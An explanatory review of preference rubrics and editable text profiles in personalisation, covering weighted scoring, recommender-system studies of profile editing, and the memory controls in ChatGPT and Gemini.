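# Letting users inspect and revise the rubrics that represent their preferences, and testing whether the rubrics hold across contexts

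## What a preference rubric is and what has to be tested

Personalisation means adapting what a computer system shows or writes to the person using it. A film service orders its catalogue differently for each subscriber, and a chat assistant may answer one person in two lines and another in two pages. To do this, the system needs a preference model, which is whatever it stores or learns in order to predict what one person will prefer. The model may consist of numbers, neural network parameters, or text.

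A preference rubric is a preference model written as separate criteria, such as "gives the recommendation before the reasons". Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and developers of language models now use them to score replies and to train models on the scores. When a rubric describes one person's taste, that person can read it and object to it. Whether objecting helps has to be tested. The rubric may be clear but describe the person inaccurately, the system may display it but act on something else, or the criteria may fit this week's emails but not next month's tutorial.

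### Numbers, text profiles and rubrics

Most recommender systems represent a user as an embedding, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the system's predictions fit the user's past behaviour. No single number stands for "likes slow films", so a user who saw the list would not know what to change. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the embedding with a description in ordinary language, "short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly".

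Language models can also store a person's preferences as numbers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) trained a model on people's ratings of chatbot replies. The training produced an embedding for each person, the length of ten tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), which the system places before whatever that person types. For some of the same people, *PRISM-X* also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write a text profile, which is a free-text description of someone's preferences without separately scored criteria. GPT-4o condensed each person's demographics, self-description and rated conversations into a brief profile for the model's instructions. Both preference models draw on much the same evidence about a person, but the person could check only the text profile.

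Readable text profiles are harder to train than embeddings. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, point out that an embedding can be trained to predict the next item the user picks, whereas many different descriptions of a user may be equally valid, so there is no single correct text to train towards. A fluent profile is therefore weak evidence that the system has captured the user's preferences.

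A rubric breaks a description of a user's preferences into parts. Someone who edits the sentence "likes concise, practical answers" in a text profile cannot tell how much "concise" matters relative to "practical". In a rubric, each would be a one-line criterion with its own verdict and weight. The user may write the criteria herself, or a model may write them from her past texts, choices or ratings, which is called rubric induction.

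### How a judge turns criteria into a score

The judge is the language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of combining its verdicts, a weighted sum:

S = Σ wₖ · sₖ, for k = 1, …, K

K is the number of criteria, and the weight wₖ is how much criterion k counts in the total. In the simplest case, sₖ is 1 if the reply meets criterion k and 0 if it does not. If the weights add up to 100, S runs from 0 to 100. A system choosing between two replies picks the one with the higher S.

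Suppose a user's rubric for questions about work has three criteria: "under 150 words", "recommendation first" and "no jargon". The assistant has drafted two replies. Reply A is short and plain, but its recommendation comes in the last line. Reply B is also plain and opens with the recommendation, but it is 220 words long.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Original weight | Weight after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
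| Under 150 words | 1 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Recommendation first | 0 | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| No jargon | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| **Score of reply A** | | | 70 | 40 |
| **Score of reply B** | | | 50 | 80 |

With the original weights, A scores 70 and B scores 50. The user decides that hunting for the recommendation annoys her more than length does, so she changes the weights to 20, 60 and 20. A now scores 40 and B scores 80, so the system should choose B.

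Both replies are free of jargon, so that criterion adds the same amount to each score, leaving S(A) − S(B) = w₁ − w₂. The choice flips exactly when "recommendation first" comes to outweigh "under 150 words". If the user had instead doubled the weight of "no jargon" and scaled the other two down in proportion, A would still have been the correct choice. A fair test of whether a system follows an edit therefore needs outputs that differ on the edited criterion.

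Poorly chosen weights can make a rubric score a wrong answer above a right one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which all criteria have equal weight, and a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Equal weights are nevertheless common. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages the yes/no verdicts on a person's criteria. Other systems use levels instead of yes/no verdicts. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), a writing tool with user-defined rubrics, multiplies each criterion's level by its weight, adds the results and divides the sum by the top level. Four criteria with weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, at levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of five, give a score of 56.

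The formula also assumes the verdicts are correct, but some are less reliable than others. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) observes that judges are close to certain about length or format but much less reliable about tone or helpfulness. In the invented rubric, a word count settles the first criterion, but the third depends on what the judge considers jargon, which may not be what the user meant. Shan and Shao attribute this kind of problem to criteria that specify what to evaluate but not how. For broad qualities such as helpfulness, they report only moderate agreement with human consensus (rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.4), even when the rubric describes each level of performance.

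In some systems, the developer puts the rubric into the prompt as an instruction to the model that writes the reply. The weights are then only text, and no sum is computed from them, so raising a weight from 30 to 60 is not guaranteed to double its effect, or to have any effect.

### What a user can do to a rubric

At a minimum, a user should be able to read the rubric. It helps if she can also see the evidence for each criterion. Suppose the system inferred "under 150 words" from five old emails, and she remembers typing all five on her phone. Seeing the emails gives her a reason to doubt the criterion that she wouldn't get from reading the criterion alone. The requirements in *CritLens* (2026), a tool for choosing between alternatives based on reviews, include showing the amount and quality of evidence for each criterion and updating the ranking as the user changes the weights.

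She can then change the rubric in several ways, and they enter the score at different places:

- Rewording changes the verdicts. "No legal jargon" lets through replies that "no jargon" would have failed.
- Deleting a criterion redistributes its weight. Without "no jargon", the original 50 and 30 become 62.5 and 37.5 once they add up to 100 again.
- Adding a criterion can reweight the rubric by accident. If she puts "gets to the point quickly" beside "recommendation first", the judge may reward the same opening sentence twice. Yang and colleagues show overlapping criteria producing the wrong winner in just this way.
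- Reweighting leaves the verdicts alone and changes what they are worth.
- Attaching a scope condition, a statement of when a criterion applies, such as "in emails to clients", switches the criterion off everywhere else.

A simple way to add a scope condition to the formula is to count only the criteria that apply to the request and divide by their total weight. Suppose the user restricts "under 150 words" to emails and then asks for a tutorial. With the original weights, the two criteria that still apply are worth 30 and 20 points. Reply A earns 20 of those 50 points and reply B earns all 50, so their scores out of 100 are 40 and 100.

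People seem to want to do more than delete what a system infers about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed users personal inferences that a model had drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. The controls they wanted included preventing an inference from being formed, correcting it, and restricting where the system may use it.

### Faithfulness, responsiveness and stability

A rubric is faithful to the user if it predicts choices of hers that nobody used to write it, and if she recognises it as hers. Researchers test prediction on held-out choices or texts, which they don't use to write the rubric, because a rubric could match the data it was written from just by summarising it. Tan and colleagues, for instance, hide each user's most recent item, write the profile from the earlier history, and check how high the hidden item ranks among 99 random ones. Qiu and colleagues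 leave out a person's latest text when their model writes the rubric.

The two halves of faithfulness can come apart. Someone may nod at "recommendation first" and go on choosing replies that build up to it.

A rubric can also predict a user's choices well without capturing anything particular to that user. "No spelling mistakes" fits nearly everyone's choices, so it lacks discrimination, the ability to distinguish what this person prefers or writes from good outputs in general. Qiu and colleagues require discrimination and also drop criteria that the person's own past texts fail to meet.

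We shouldn't expect a rubric to predict a person's choices perfectly, because people contradict themselves. The benchmark for any model that predicts a person's answers is self-consistency, which is how well those answers agree with each other. If someone who sees the same two replies twice picks the same one only 80% of the time, a rubric that matches her choices 75% of the time is doing rather well. Kirk and colleagues compared simulated users with such a benchmark, and the simulations fell far below it on individual judgements.

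A system is responsive to edits if changing the rubric changes its behaviour as a reader would expect from the wording of the change. In the example, changing the numbers to 20, 60 and 20 should bring up reply B.

A preference is stable over time if a person gives the same answer when asked about the same thing again later, while a criterion is stable across contexts if it keeps predicting that person's choices when the task, topic or audience changes.

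A rubric can pass any of these tests and fail another. If the system switches to reply B as soon as the user changes the weights, it has responded correctly to her edit, but it would do the same with a stranger's weights, so the switch doesn't show that the rubric represents her preferences. A rubric can also fit her well and predict her held-out choices while the system ranks replies with an embedding and shows the rubric only as an explanation. She then edits the weights, sees 80 against 40 on the screen, and still receives A, because her edits don't affect the ranking. Or the rubric may pass both tests in March, when she approves it, and be out of date by September because she has a new manager who wants the reasoning first.

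When the user moves weight from length to the recommendation, she may be correcting a bad inference, or she may have changed her mind, perhaps because of the replies in front of her. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which people added, split and revised their criteria as they saw more outputs. A researcher can't tell correction from change by looking at the edit alone, and needs the user's choices from both before and after it.

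### When variation is a missing scope condition

A person may want short emails and long tutorials. A rubric that contains only "under 150 words" will be right about her emails and wrong about her tutorials, and her choices will look inconsistent in a sample that mixes the two. They will look consistent once the sample is split by task. The rubric needs a scope condition that limits the rule to emails. Averaging her two preferences into "about 600 words" would make her emails too long and her tutorials too short.

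*EXACT* (2026) documents cases like hers in real data, where users prefer detailed replies on one topic and concise ones on another. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated users, includes cases of both scope and change. In its "contrastive" cases, a person holds opposite preferences in two contexts, like the researcher who stresses classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods with another. In its "changing" cases, a person's preference in the same context reverses over time. This suggests testing for change by repeating the question later in the same context, and testing for scope by varying the context within a short period. A single contradiction may be neither, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) treats isolated contradictions as noise and infers a new preference only from repeated patterns.

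Psychologists faced the same problem with character traits. *How Stable, Really?* reports that traits are moderately consistent over long periods, but behaviour varies a great deal from one situation to the next. *Micro-Discipline* summarises one explanation, which is that people are consistent in their if–then patterns. A person might reliably stay calm under routine pressure and react sharply to rejection. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* measured this kind of consistency by asking participants to rate how regularly they performed 80 behaviours. Agreement between participants was only about .30, yet regressions fitted to each participant separately explained a median of roughly 75 per cent of the variance in that participant's ratings, which is far too much to be noise. Because these are self-reports about habits, they make it plausible that preferences also vary systematically,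 but do not establish it.

Current assistants are bad at judging when a stored preference applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the stored preference and the request stay the same and only the circumstances differ. In one pair, the user's stored preference is for single-origin pour-over coffee and nothing else, and the user wants advice on ordering at a market stall. The user has plenty of credit on a wristband in the first situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 picked the suitable reply from a list both times, but when it wrote its own answer, it recommended skipping the urn and visiting another shop. Across eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, both written answers suited their situations in only 3.6 to 18.3 per cent of pairs. The failure is large enough that the conclusion holds even though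 another language model graded the answers and the count leaves out answers that covered both possibilities, which are sometimes sensible.

A rubric's author can explain away any wrong prediction by adding a scope condition that excludes it, so a new condition must prove accurate on held-out choices from the context it names. Broader criteria avoid this problem but may not settle specific decisions, as *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) illustrates. Its participants did not reuse particular interface forms across sessions more often than a shuffled comparison would predict, though they rarely faced the same decision twice. When asked, they could name broader preferences such as "clean layouts", but these did not determine what the interface should do in a particular context.

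## Editable text profiles in recommender systems

Radlinski and colleagues proposed that a recommender's only information about a user be a short, readable text summary. One model writes the summary from the user's ratings, reviews or viewing history, and another ranks items using only that summary. A system that follows this rule can't display one profile and act on another, which would be the most obvious reason for a user's edit to have no effect.

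They illustrate the benefit with an imaginary film fan who gave low ratings to *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. The system infers that she dislikes romantic comedies, Second World War films and complicated plots. She rewrites the summary to say that she dislikes drunken behaviour, enjoys more refined romantic comedies, and will tolerate violence if the cinematography is good enough. The system then recommends *Roman Holiday* and *No Country for Old Men*.

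Editable text profiles were also proposed for other reasons. A brief interest can fill someone's recommendations long after it has ended, and deleting a sentence from a profile is quicker than outweighing old clicks with new ones. Users can also describe what they would like to watch in future, which their history doesn't show. New users with no history can start by writing a profile, and anyone can take their profile to another service.

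Radlinski and colleagues also foresaw many of the problems later studies ran into. A longer summary captures more of a person's taste but takes more effort to check. Two people may both ask for "funny" films and mean different things. What people say they like often differs from what they choose, so the same summary may not both predict a person's choices and win her approval. A short text also can't list every film she has seen, so the system needs information from outside the text to avoid recommending repeats, which weakens the rule that recommendations depend only on the text.

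Their own evidence was slight. They gave LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, three examples of requests with suitable films, followed by new requests. For funny films about space exploration, it suggested *Guardians of the Galaxy* and *Spaceballs*. It also incorrectly described *Se7en* as revealing its killer at the start. Each request covered a single interest, but a real profile must cover a person's whole taste.

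### Building a profile from reviews

In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) built and tested a recommender system with editable text profiles. No large collection of user-written profiles existed, so they generated profiles from about 609,000 reviews on Amazon (films and television) and TripAdvisor (hotels).

Each review comes with a star rating, which they rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and a sentence from which software extracts one feature. "The swimming pool is fantastic" yields "pool". The system then scores how much each feature f matters to the user:

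U(f) = |r(f)| · cov(f) · sig(f)

r(f) is the user's average rating for items with that feature, cov(f) is the share of her items that have it, and sig(f) is how many standard errors the average lies from zero, capped at two. Suppose a traveller has reviewed 40 hotels, and 10 of the reviews mention the pool, with an average rating of 0.6. If that average is at least two standard errors from zero, the pool scores 0.6 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.3. Breakfast, mentioned in two reviews with an average rating of 0.9, scores at most 0.9 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.09. The formula ignores the sign of the average, so strong dislikes can also get into the profile, but features she cares about and seldom mentions can't.

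The system takes the top five features, with five reviews for each, and has a small language model (Llama 2 or Mistral) summarise them in a first-person profile of at most 200 tokens. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, learns to predict the rating from the profile and the title of a film or hotel, without an identifier for the user or the item.

Ramos and colleagues compared the text version's errors with those of matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns an embedding for every user and every item. With Mistral's profiles, the text version's root mean squared error (measured in stars, with large misses weighted heavily) was 0.941 on Amazon and 0.804 on TripAdvisor, about 2 per cent worse than matrix factorisation's 0.925 and 0.786. By mean absolute error, which gives large misses less weight, the text version was slightly better on Amazon and slightly worse on TripAdvisor.

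This is a small sacrifice for a readable profile, but the comparison doesn't show how much the profile contributed, because no baseline used the same GPT-2 with a blank profile or a stranger's. A model can predict many ratings just from which titles are generally liked. The profile did contribute something, since errors shrank as Ramos and colleagues raised the number of features from one to five, with smaller gains each time. Five master's students judged 90 per cent of the film profiles relevant to the reviews behind them, and 75 per cent concise. The students were reading about strangers, so their judgements don't show whether users would recognise themselves in their own profiles.

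To test whether recommendations respond to profile edits, Ramos and colleagues chose 200 users whose profiles expressed no preference about a feature such as comedy, and had Mistral rewrite each profile so that the user liked it. GPT-2 then ranked 200 items, half of which had the feature. For every feature they tried, its share of the top ten rose in each of five repetitions, without retraining. They had to raise the profile length limit from 200 tokens to 300, because a full profile had no room for a new preference.

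Removing a preference from a profile had much less effect than adding one. When Llama 2 rewrote profiles so that the user no longer liked something, that thing's share of the top ten recommendations fell only slightly. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where the average rating was four stars out of five, so GPT-2 had seen very few profiles that mentioned a dislike.

These models are several generations old, and the figures are now of historical interest. Researchers still study the method. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) aims to check the accuracy claim using the original profiles. *SteerEval* (2026), a benchmark for responsiveness to profile edits, argues more broadly that earlier tests overlooked most of the ways people might want to change a text profile.

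### Routing predictions through concepts

LACE, which Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023), in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, built mainly for recommending scientific papers, replaces the paragraph with a list of concepts such as "sentiment analysis". The user can switch each concept on or off, so the list is closer to a rubric than a text profile is. LACE belongs to a family called concept bottleneck models, which first turn their input into human-readable concepts and then make the prediction from those concepts. It works in four steps:

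1. A language model turns every sentence in the user's saved papers into an embedding, and does the same for every concept in a large inventory. For one pair of datasets the inventory held 116,000 scientific phrases.
2. The concepts closest to the user's sentences become her profile.
3. An algorithm assigns each sentence to a few of these concepts and takes a weighted average of the sentences under each one. This average is the concept's personal value.
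4. LACE ranks new papers by how close their sentences lie to the personal values, counting only the closest fifth of the profile.

If the user switches off "sentiment analysis", LACE drops that concept's personal value from the ranking, along with whatever her papers contributed to it. If she renames a concept, LACE reassigns the sentences to concepts. Edits therefore affect the recommendations only through the concepts.

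LACE's rankings depend on more than the words of the profile, though. Two researchers may both have "sentiment analysis" on their lists and get different papers, because the numerical values behind the phrase come from their own libraries. Mysore and colleagues measured how much these hidden values matter by ranking papers from the concept words alone. They scored the rankings with NDCG, which is higher when the right items are near the top and reaches 100 when the order is perfect. On one dataset, with papers that the model hadn't seen in training, the score fell from 29.4 to 12.7. Without any training on user behaviour, it fell from 27.5 to 3.9. Most of LACE's accuracy thus depends on numbers that the user can't read, though she can switch them off one concept at a time.

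The bottleneck also reduces accuracy when plenty of data about other users is available. On the same dataset, LACE scored 8.9 for papers that were in the training data, while a matrix factorisation method scored 16.8. Using matrix factorisation to pick 100 papers and LACE to reorder them gave the best score, 24.9, but then no edit can bring in a paper from outside the 100.

In simulations, selecting a single concept raised its presence in the top 20 from 37 to 50 per cent by the study's recall measure, while excluding it lowered the figure only to 26. Swapping a concept for a near-synonym left accuracy almost unchanged, which is reassuring because Radlinski and colleagues worried that small changes in wording might greatly change the results.

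Twenty computer science researchers then used LACE for up to 25 minutes each. They first corrected their profiles, deleting about five concepts and adding one on average. After that, they mostly switched concepts on and off and seldom wrote new ones. With saved papers counted as correct, NDCG for the top 20 papers rose from 72 to 86.

The same people used a comparison system without concepts, where they could tune the results only by excluding some of the papers that the system had started from. With that system, the score rose from 69 to 82. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that giving users control improves recommendations within an hour, but it doesn't show that readable concepts improve them more than excluding papers does.

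### Profiles from songs, images and video

A system that learns from reviews or abstracts gets little information about how a song sounds. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds profiles from the items themselves. One model describes each film trailer, music clip or photograph of a garment in words, without being given its title, product number or artist. A second model condenses the descriptions of everything the user has bought, watched or played into a text profile. A text encoder turns this profile into an embedding, which training brings close to the one an ordinary recommender has learned for the same user. A copy of that recommender's scoring component, adjusted to work from text, then ranks the catalogue.

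They attached this system, CCBR, to seven existing recommenders and tested it on people whose data they had not used in training. The table shows the loss of accuracy relative to each original recommender, calculated from NDCG scores for the top 100 items.

| Catalogue | Smallest loss among the seven | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Clothes | 2.9% | 17.8% |
| Songs | 9.1% | 32.2% |

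Öncel and colleagues call the loss in performance modest, which is fair for films but hard to justify for songs, where the loss is as much as a third. The size of the song catalogue may be part of the reason. It is the largest of the three, with about 31,000 items, and a short paragraph has to distinguish among all of them. A newer text encoder recovered some of the loss, raising scores on songs by 14 per cent on average.

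For a user with a known history, CCBR can also bypass the text profile and use the average of her items' embeddings, which is more accurate. It uses the text when she is new or has edited her profile. In such a system, even a sensible first edit might make her recommendations worse by moving her to the less accurate method.

All the edits were again simulated. A language model added or removed one concept in a profile, and Öncel and colleagues compared the concept's share of the top 20 items before and after. For films, removing a concept worked well, but the effect of adding one varied by genre. Drama, which covers half the catalogue, was hard to increase or reduce. For clothes, edits to common products such as socks and boots had strong effects, while edits to rare ones such as slippers had almost none. People might well edit their profiles because they want something unusual, which is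 where editing gives them the least control.

Öncel and colleagues' most useful result concerns dislikes. They took profiles that mentioned enjoying a genre, such as horror, and changed them to say that the user disliked it. The ordinary version of CCBR, whose training profiles contained only likes, did not consistently recommend less of the genre. A version whose training profiles also listed dislikes, taken from films that users had rated two stars or lower, consistently recommended less of it. This supports Ramos and colleagues' explanation of their own failure. It also means that a user of the ordinary version who is tired of horror would do better to delete the word "horror" than to write that she dislikes it, even though she would probably expect the stated dislike to work.

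### What MovieLens users did with their profiles

In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave editable profiles to regular users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They began with a survey in October 2024, which 266 active users completed. Respondents generally thought the site's existing page of rating statistics helped them understand their own taste, but was less helpful for understanding why the site recommended particular films. Many asked for a short AI-written explanation.

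The second phase was an eight-week field trial that began on 29 March 2025. The site offered 1,775 active users a "self-portrait" with three editable boxes, covering what they had liked in the past year, their long-term likes and their long-term dislikes. For the two long-term boxes, the system took the top and bottom quarters of a user's ratings, grouped the films' tags by theme, and had GPT-4o-mini write a sentence about each group. When a user had rated enough new films, the system rewrote the text, with the user's edits in the prompt as context. The third phase combined the site's logs with a second survey, which went to everyone who had edited a profile but was completed by only 26 people.

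Sun and colleagues kept the profile separate from the recommender, so nothing users wrote affected their recommendations. The trial therefore provides evidence about how faithfully the profile represented the user, but not about whether recommendations would respond to edits.

Over the eight weeks, 216 people, or 12 per cent, edited their self-portrait at least once, making 1.9 edits each on average. Sun and colleagues classified the edits by how similar the new text was to the old. Users left nearly two-thirds of the sentences about long-term likes more or less intact, often reworded those about recent interests, and removed or replaced more than half of those about dislikes. One user, described as not caring for films starring Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore, deleted every name but Moore's. Another, described as disliking strong female characters, "such as Sarah Michelle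 Gellar", replaced the sentence with "Reality TV is garbage".

Dislikes are probably harder to infer because a low rating doesn't include a reason. Someone may give three films low ratings because of their plots, and the system may infer a dislike of an actor who appears in all three. Recommenders are also poor at acting on dislikes, so the statements that users most need to correct may be the ones where a correction changes the recommendations least.

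Before the trial, three researchers compared 100 sets of summaries with the groups of tags behind them and found 98 per cent factually accurate. But in the second survey, users reported that the text did little to help them understand their preferences, and their overall satisfaction was moderate. One said they rated films after watching them with other people, so the ratings reflected the company as well as their own taste. Others complained that the summaries drew sweeping conclusions from a few films or mentioned directors they had never heard of. One called the model "a global averaging calculator". So a summary can match the data and still misrepresent the user. The survey can't establish how common such complaints are, because it received only 26 replies, all from people who had found something to edit.

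A user's approval of a text profile does not establish that it will produce good recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025), a study of text profiles for recommending scientific papers, cites music research that found only a weak correlation between how well listeners felt a profile represented them and how well its recommendations performed.

Sun and colleagues also report that people who edited their profiles used the site more. Those who edited once viewed 226 per cent more films than people who never edited, and those who edited at least twice changed 149 per cent more of their old ratings. The analysis adjusted for each person's activity in the preceding eight weeks, but there was no control group, the people who chose to edit were already more active, and the statistical effects were small. Greater engagement is at least as likely to be a cause of editing as a result of it, so the study's conclusion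 that reviewing the summary "directly leads to" more engagement goes too far. Edits peaked in the second week and then declined. Sun and colleagues interpret the decline as the text converging on how users saw themselves, but a loss of interest would produce the same pattern.

### When editing makes recommendations worse or changes nothing

To find out whether editing helps, researchers need to compare people who can edit their profiles with people who use the same system but can't. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of YourNews, a personalised news service that let users see and change their interest profiles. The researchers had expected editing to help. According to a passage quoted in the 2007 blog post *Explicit vs. implicit data for news personalization*, all the objective measures, including recommendation quality,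 were lower on average for the system with editable profiles. Users still liked having control and trusted the system more for it.

Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007), in *NewsMe*, reached a similar conclusion about another news service and advised caution in letting users manipulate their profiles. Brusilovsky worked on both systems, so the two results aren't fully independent. Radlinski and colleagues mention that users of earlier information filters, described in a 1963 survey, could edit their profiles but failed to improve the results. They suspect that the keyword profiles of the time caused the failure and argue that better language technology justifies another attempt. They may be right, but neither the LACE study nor the MovieLens trial included a group that used the same system without the ability to edit.

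A user's edit can do harm by deleting a phrase that looks irrelevant but was helping the system find articles she wanted. She may also edit her profile to describe the reader she would like to be. If she removes "celebrity news" but keeps clicking on it, the edit will look like a mistake when tested against her clicks, although she may be glad of the change. Such edits can't fully explain the results at YourNews, because *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* also warns of harm to the users' own performance.

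Other edits have little effect or are later undone. A large recommender first selects candidates and then ranks them, so an edit that affects only the ranking can't retrieve items left out in the first stage. The next automatic update may also restore a sentence the user deleted, which can happen in an assistant's memory too. Radlinski and colleagues suggested keeping statements the user has confirmed separate from those the system has inferred. *CLEAR* (2026) addresses both problems in an existing recommender. Its design gives a user's explicit edits precedence over inferred interests and applies them in both candidate selection and ranking, and its evaluation measures the components that use the edits.

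Large platforms have begun to offer such controls. Öncel and colleagues note that Instagram lets users adjust and reset the interests behind their recommendations in Reels, its short-video feed. They cite Instagram's own 2025 announcement but no independent measurement of how much the control changes what people see. An outside researcher could measure this by setting up pairs of accounts that watch the same videos, changing one interest in one account of each pair, and comparing the two feeds over the following weeks.

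## Memory and profile controls in chat assistants

Chat assistants also write text profiles of their users, but from conversations instead of ratings. Conversations are harder to interpret. A low rating is the user's opinion of a film, but a chat may contain a pasted job advert, a question on behalf of a friend, or an email in somebody else's voice, so the assistant has to work out which parts describe the user. Companies call the resulting profile "memory" and now let users read and correct some of it.

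### What users can see and change

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, saved details to a list, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and selects what to keep. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* that a more capable version followed in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, users can review the results in a generated summary. The new version went first to paying users in the United States.

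Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, from August 2025, introduced a setting, on by default, that lets Gemini learn from past chats. Gemini has since gained its own memory summary, and by autumn 2026 Google's help centre listed an article on viewing and managing it.

The table shows the main controls in ChatGPT and Gemini. The ChatGPT rows describe the controls as of October 2026. Gemini's saved-information row comes from older instructions, which use 2025 menu names.

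| Where the assistant keeps it | Who writes it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: custom instructions | The user | Write guidance about herself and about how ChatGPT should reply |
| ChatGPT: saved memories (the older system) | ChatGPT, sometimes at the user's request | Edit or delete single items |
| ChatGPT: memory summary | ChatGPT | Correct a passage, ask ChatGPT not to mention it, or delete it |
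| Gemini: saved information | The user | Add, edit or delete single items |
| Gemini: memory summary | Gemini | Rewrite or delete any line |

Gemini lets users edit their summary more directly than ChatGPT does. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a bulleted list that users can edit like an ordinary document, with a dated history of their changes. Google says the feature is limited to adults in the United States with a paid plan, although the reviewer for Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* could open it on a free account. In ChatGPT, users highlight a passage and type a correction, and the model presumably does the rewording.

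Neither company promises that users can see everything that affects a reply. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The page doesn't mention any label that distinguishes lines the user stated from lines the system inferred. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that the record has become harder to audit now that it is an evolving profile instead of a list of notes.

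ChatGPT can list "Sources" below a reply, such as a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction or an email, and the user can sometimes mark a source as not relevant. OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete. Google wrote in 2025 that Gemini "may indicate" when it uses past chats, and now says that Gemini will try to reference or explain what it took from connected apps. These disclosures help a user find a bad item, but an item used in a reply may not have changed it. A ChatGPT user can check the effect of her whole profile by repeating a request in a temporary chat with personalisation off, but this doesn't isolate the effect of a single memory.

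Some controls roughly limit when a preference applies. OpenAI lets users say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. With project-only memory, which OpenAI's help page describes in the context of regulated workplaces, chats inside a project can't draw on chats outside it, or the reverse. A user who wants brief emails at work and long explanations elsewhere could use projects to keep those preferences separate, as long as each project calls for only one of them.

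Users can also move a profile between companies, as Radlinski and colleagues hoped. Google's *Make the switch* describes an import feature that gives the user a prompt to paste into her old assistant. She then pastes the resulting summary into Gemini. Another model wrote that summary, so she has good reason to read it before importing it.

Anthropic announced memory for its assistant, Claude, in 2025. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites that announcement in a passage on memory interfaces that let users read and delete what the assistant has stored.

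### Why a deleted sentence can come back

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* distinguishes memory, the facts a system extracts from what a user typed, from inference, the conclusions it draws that the user never stated. In its example, Alice asks an assistant to help with a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has stated that she wants sick leave, but a model can also guess her position at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health.

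OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user asked ChatGPT to remember from information it picks up in past chats, such as a passing remark that she likes Thai food. The same setting covers both these remarks and conclusions ChatGPT draws about her that she never stated, so switching off the use of chat history affects both.

The distinction matters most when a user deletes a line from a summary. Suppose the summary contains "prefers brief answers", which the system inferred from thirty chats in which the user asked for a shorter version. Deleting the line leaves those chats in place, and the background process may well reach the same conclusion when it next reads them. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that if a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

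OpenAI advises users who want to remove a saved memory fully to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, along with any copies in files or connected apps. A user can do this for a home address she typed once. But if the assistant inferred her preference for brevity from thirty conversations, she would have to delete all thirty, along with the work in them.

She could instead choose "Don't mention this again", but this leaves the underlying chats in place, and OpenAI promises only to reduce future references. It also works poorly for style preferences, because an assistant can stop mentioning that someone likes brief answers and still give them. Telling ChatGPT not to *use* the information, which OpenAI also suggests, is closer to what she wants.

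A correction such as "I asked for short versions because those were text messages" is more informative than a deletion because it includes the reason the old evidence is misleading. But OpenAI's help page doesn't cover what happens when a correction conflicts with the chats. If a system kept confirmed statements separate from inferred ones, as Radlinski and colleagues proposed for recommenders, it could give the correction priority.

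Automatic updating is meant to keep memories current. In OpenAI's example, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The assistant can make that change from the date alone, but to know whether a user still wants brief answers, it needs new evidence from her choices or has to ask her.

### Over-summarised and misapplied memories

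For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about assistants' memory, using ChatGPT as the main example. The participants were aged 19 to 27, and most were students. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up stored items that seem relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input.

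Many participants misunderstood how memory works. Some believed that it lasted only as long as one chat window, and others thought that their conversations went straight into the model's general training. A third group more accurately believed that the system summarises what a user types and selects what to keep, and several people said that they didn't know. Such beliefs affect whether people use the controls, because someone who thinks that closing a window erases everything has no reason to look for a list of memories. One participant had switched the feature on without ever opening the page for managing it.

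One participant objected to over-summarised memories and wanted users to edit them, with "no need for the LLM to refine". A summary can turn "keep this email short, he reads on his phone" into "likes short emails", which loses the condition that made the request sensible. A participant who had asked about combustion complained that the subject later came up in unrelated coursework.

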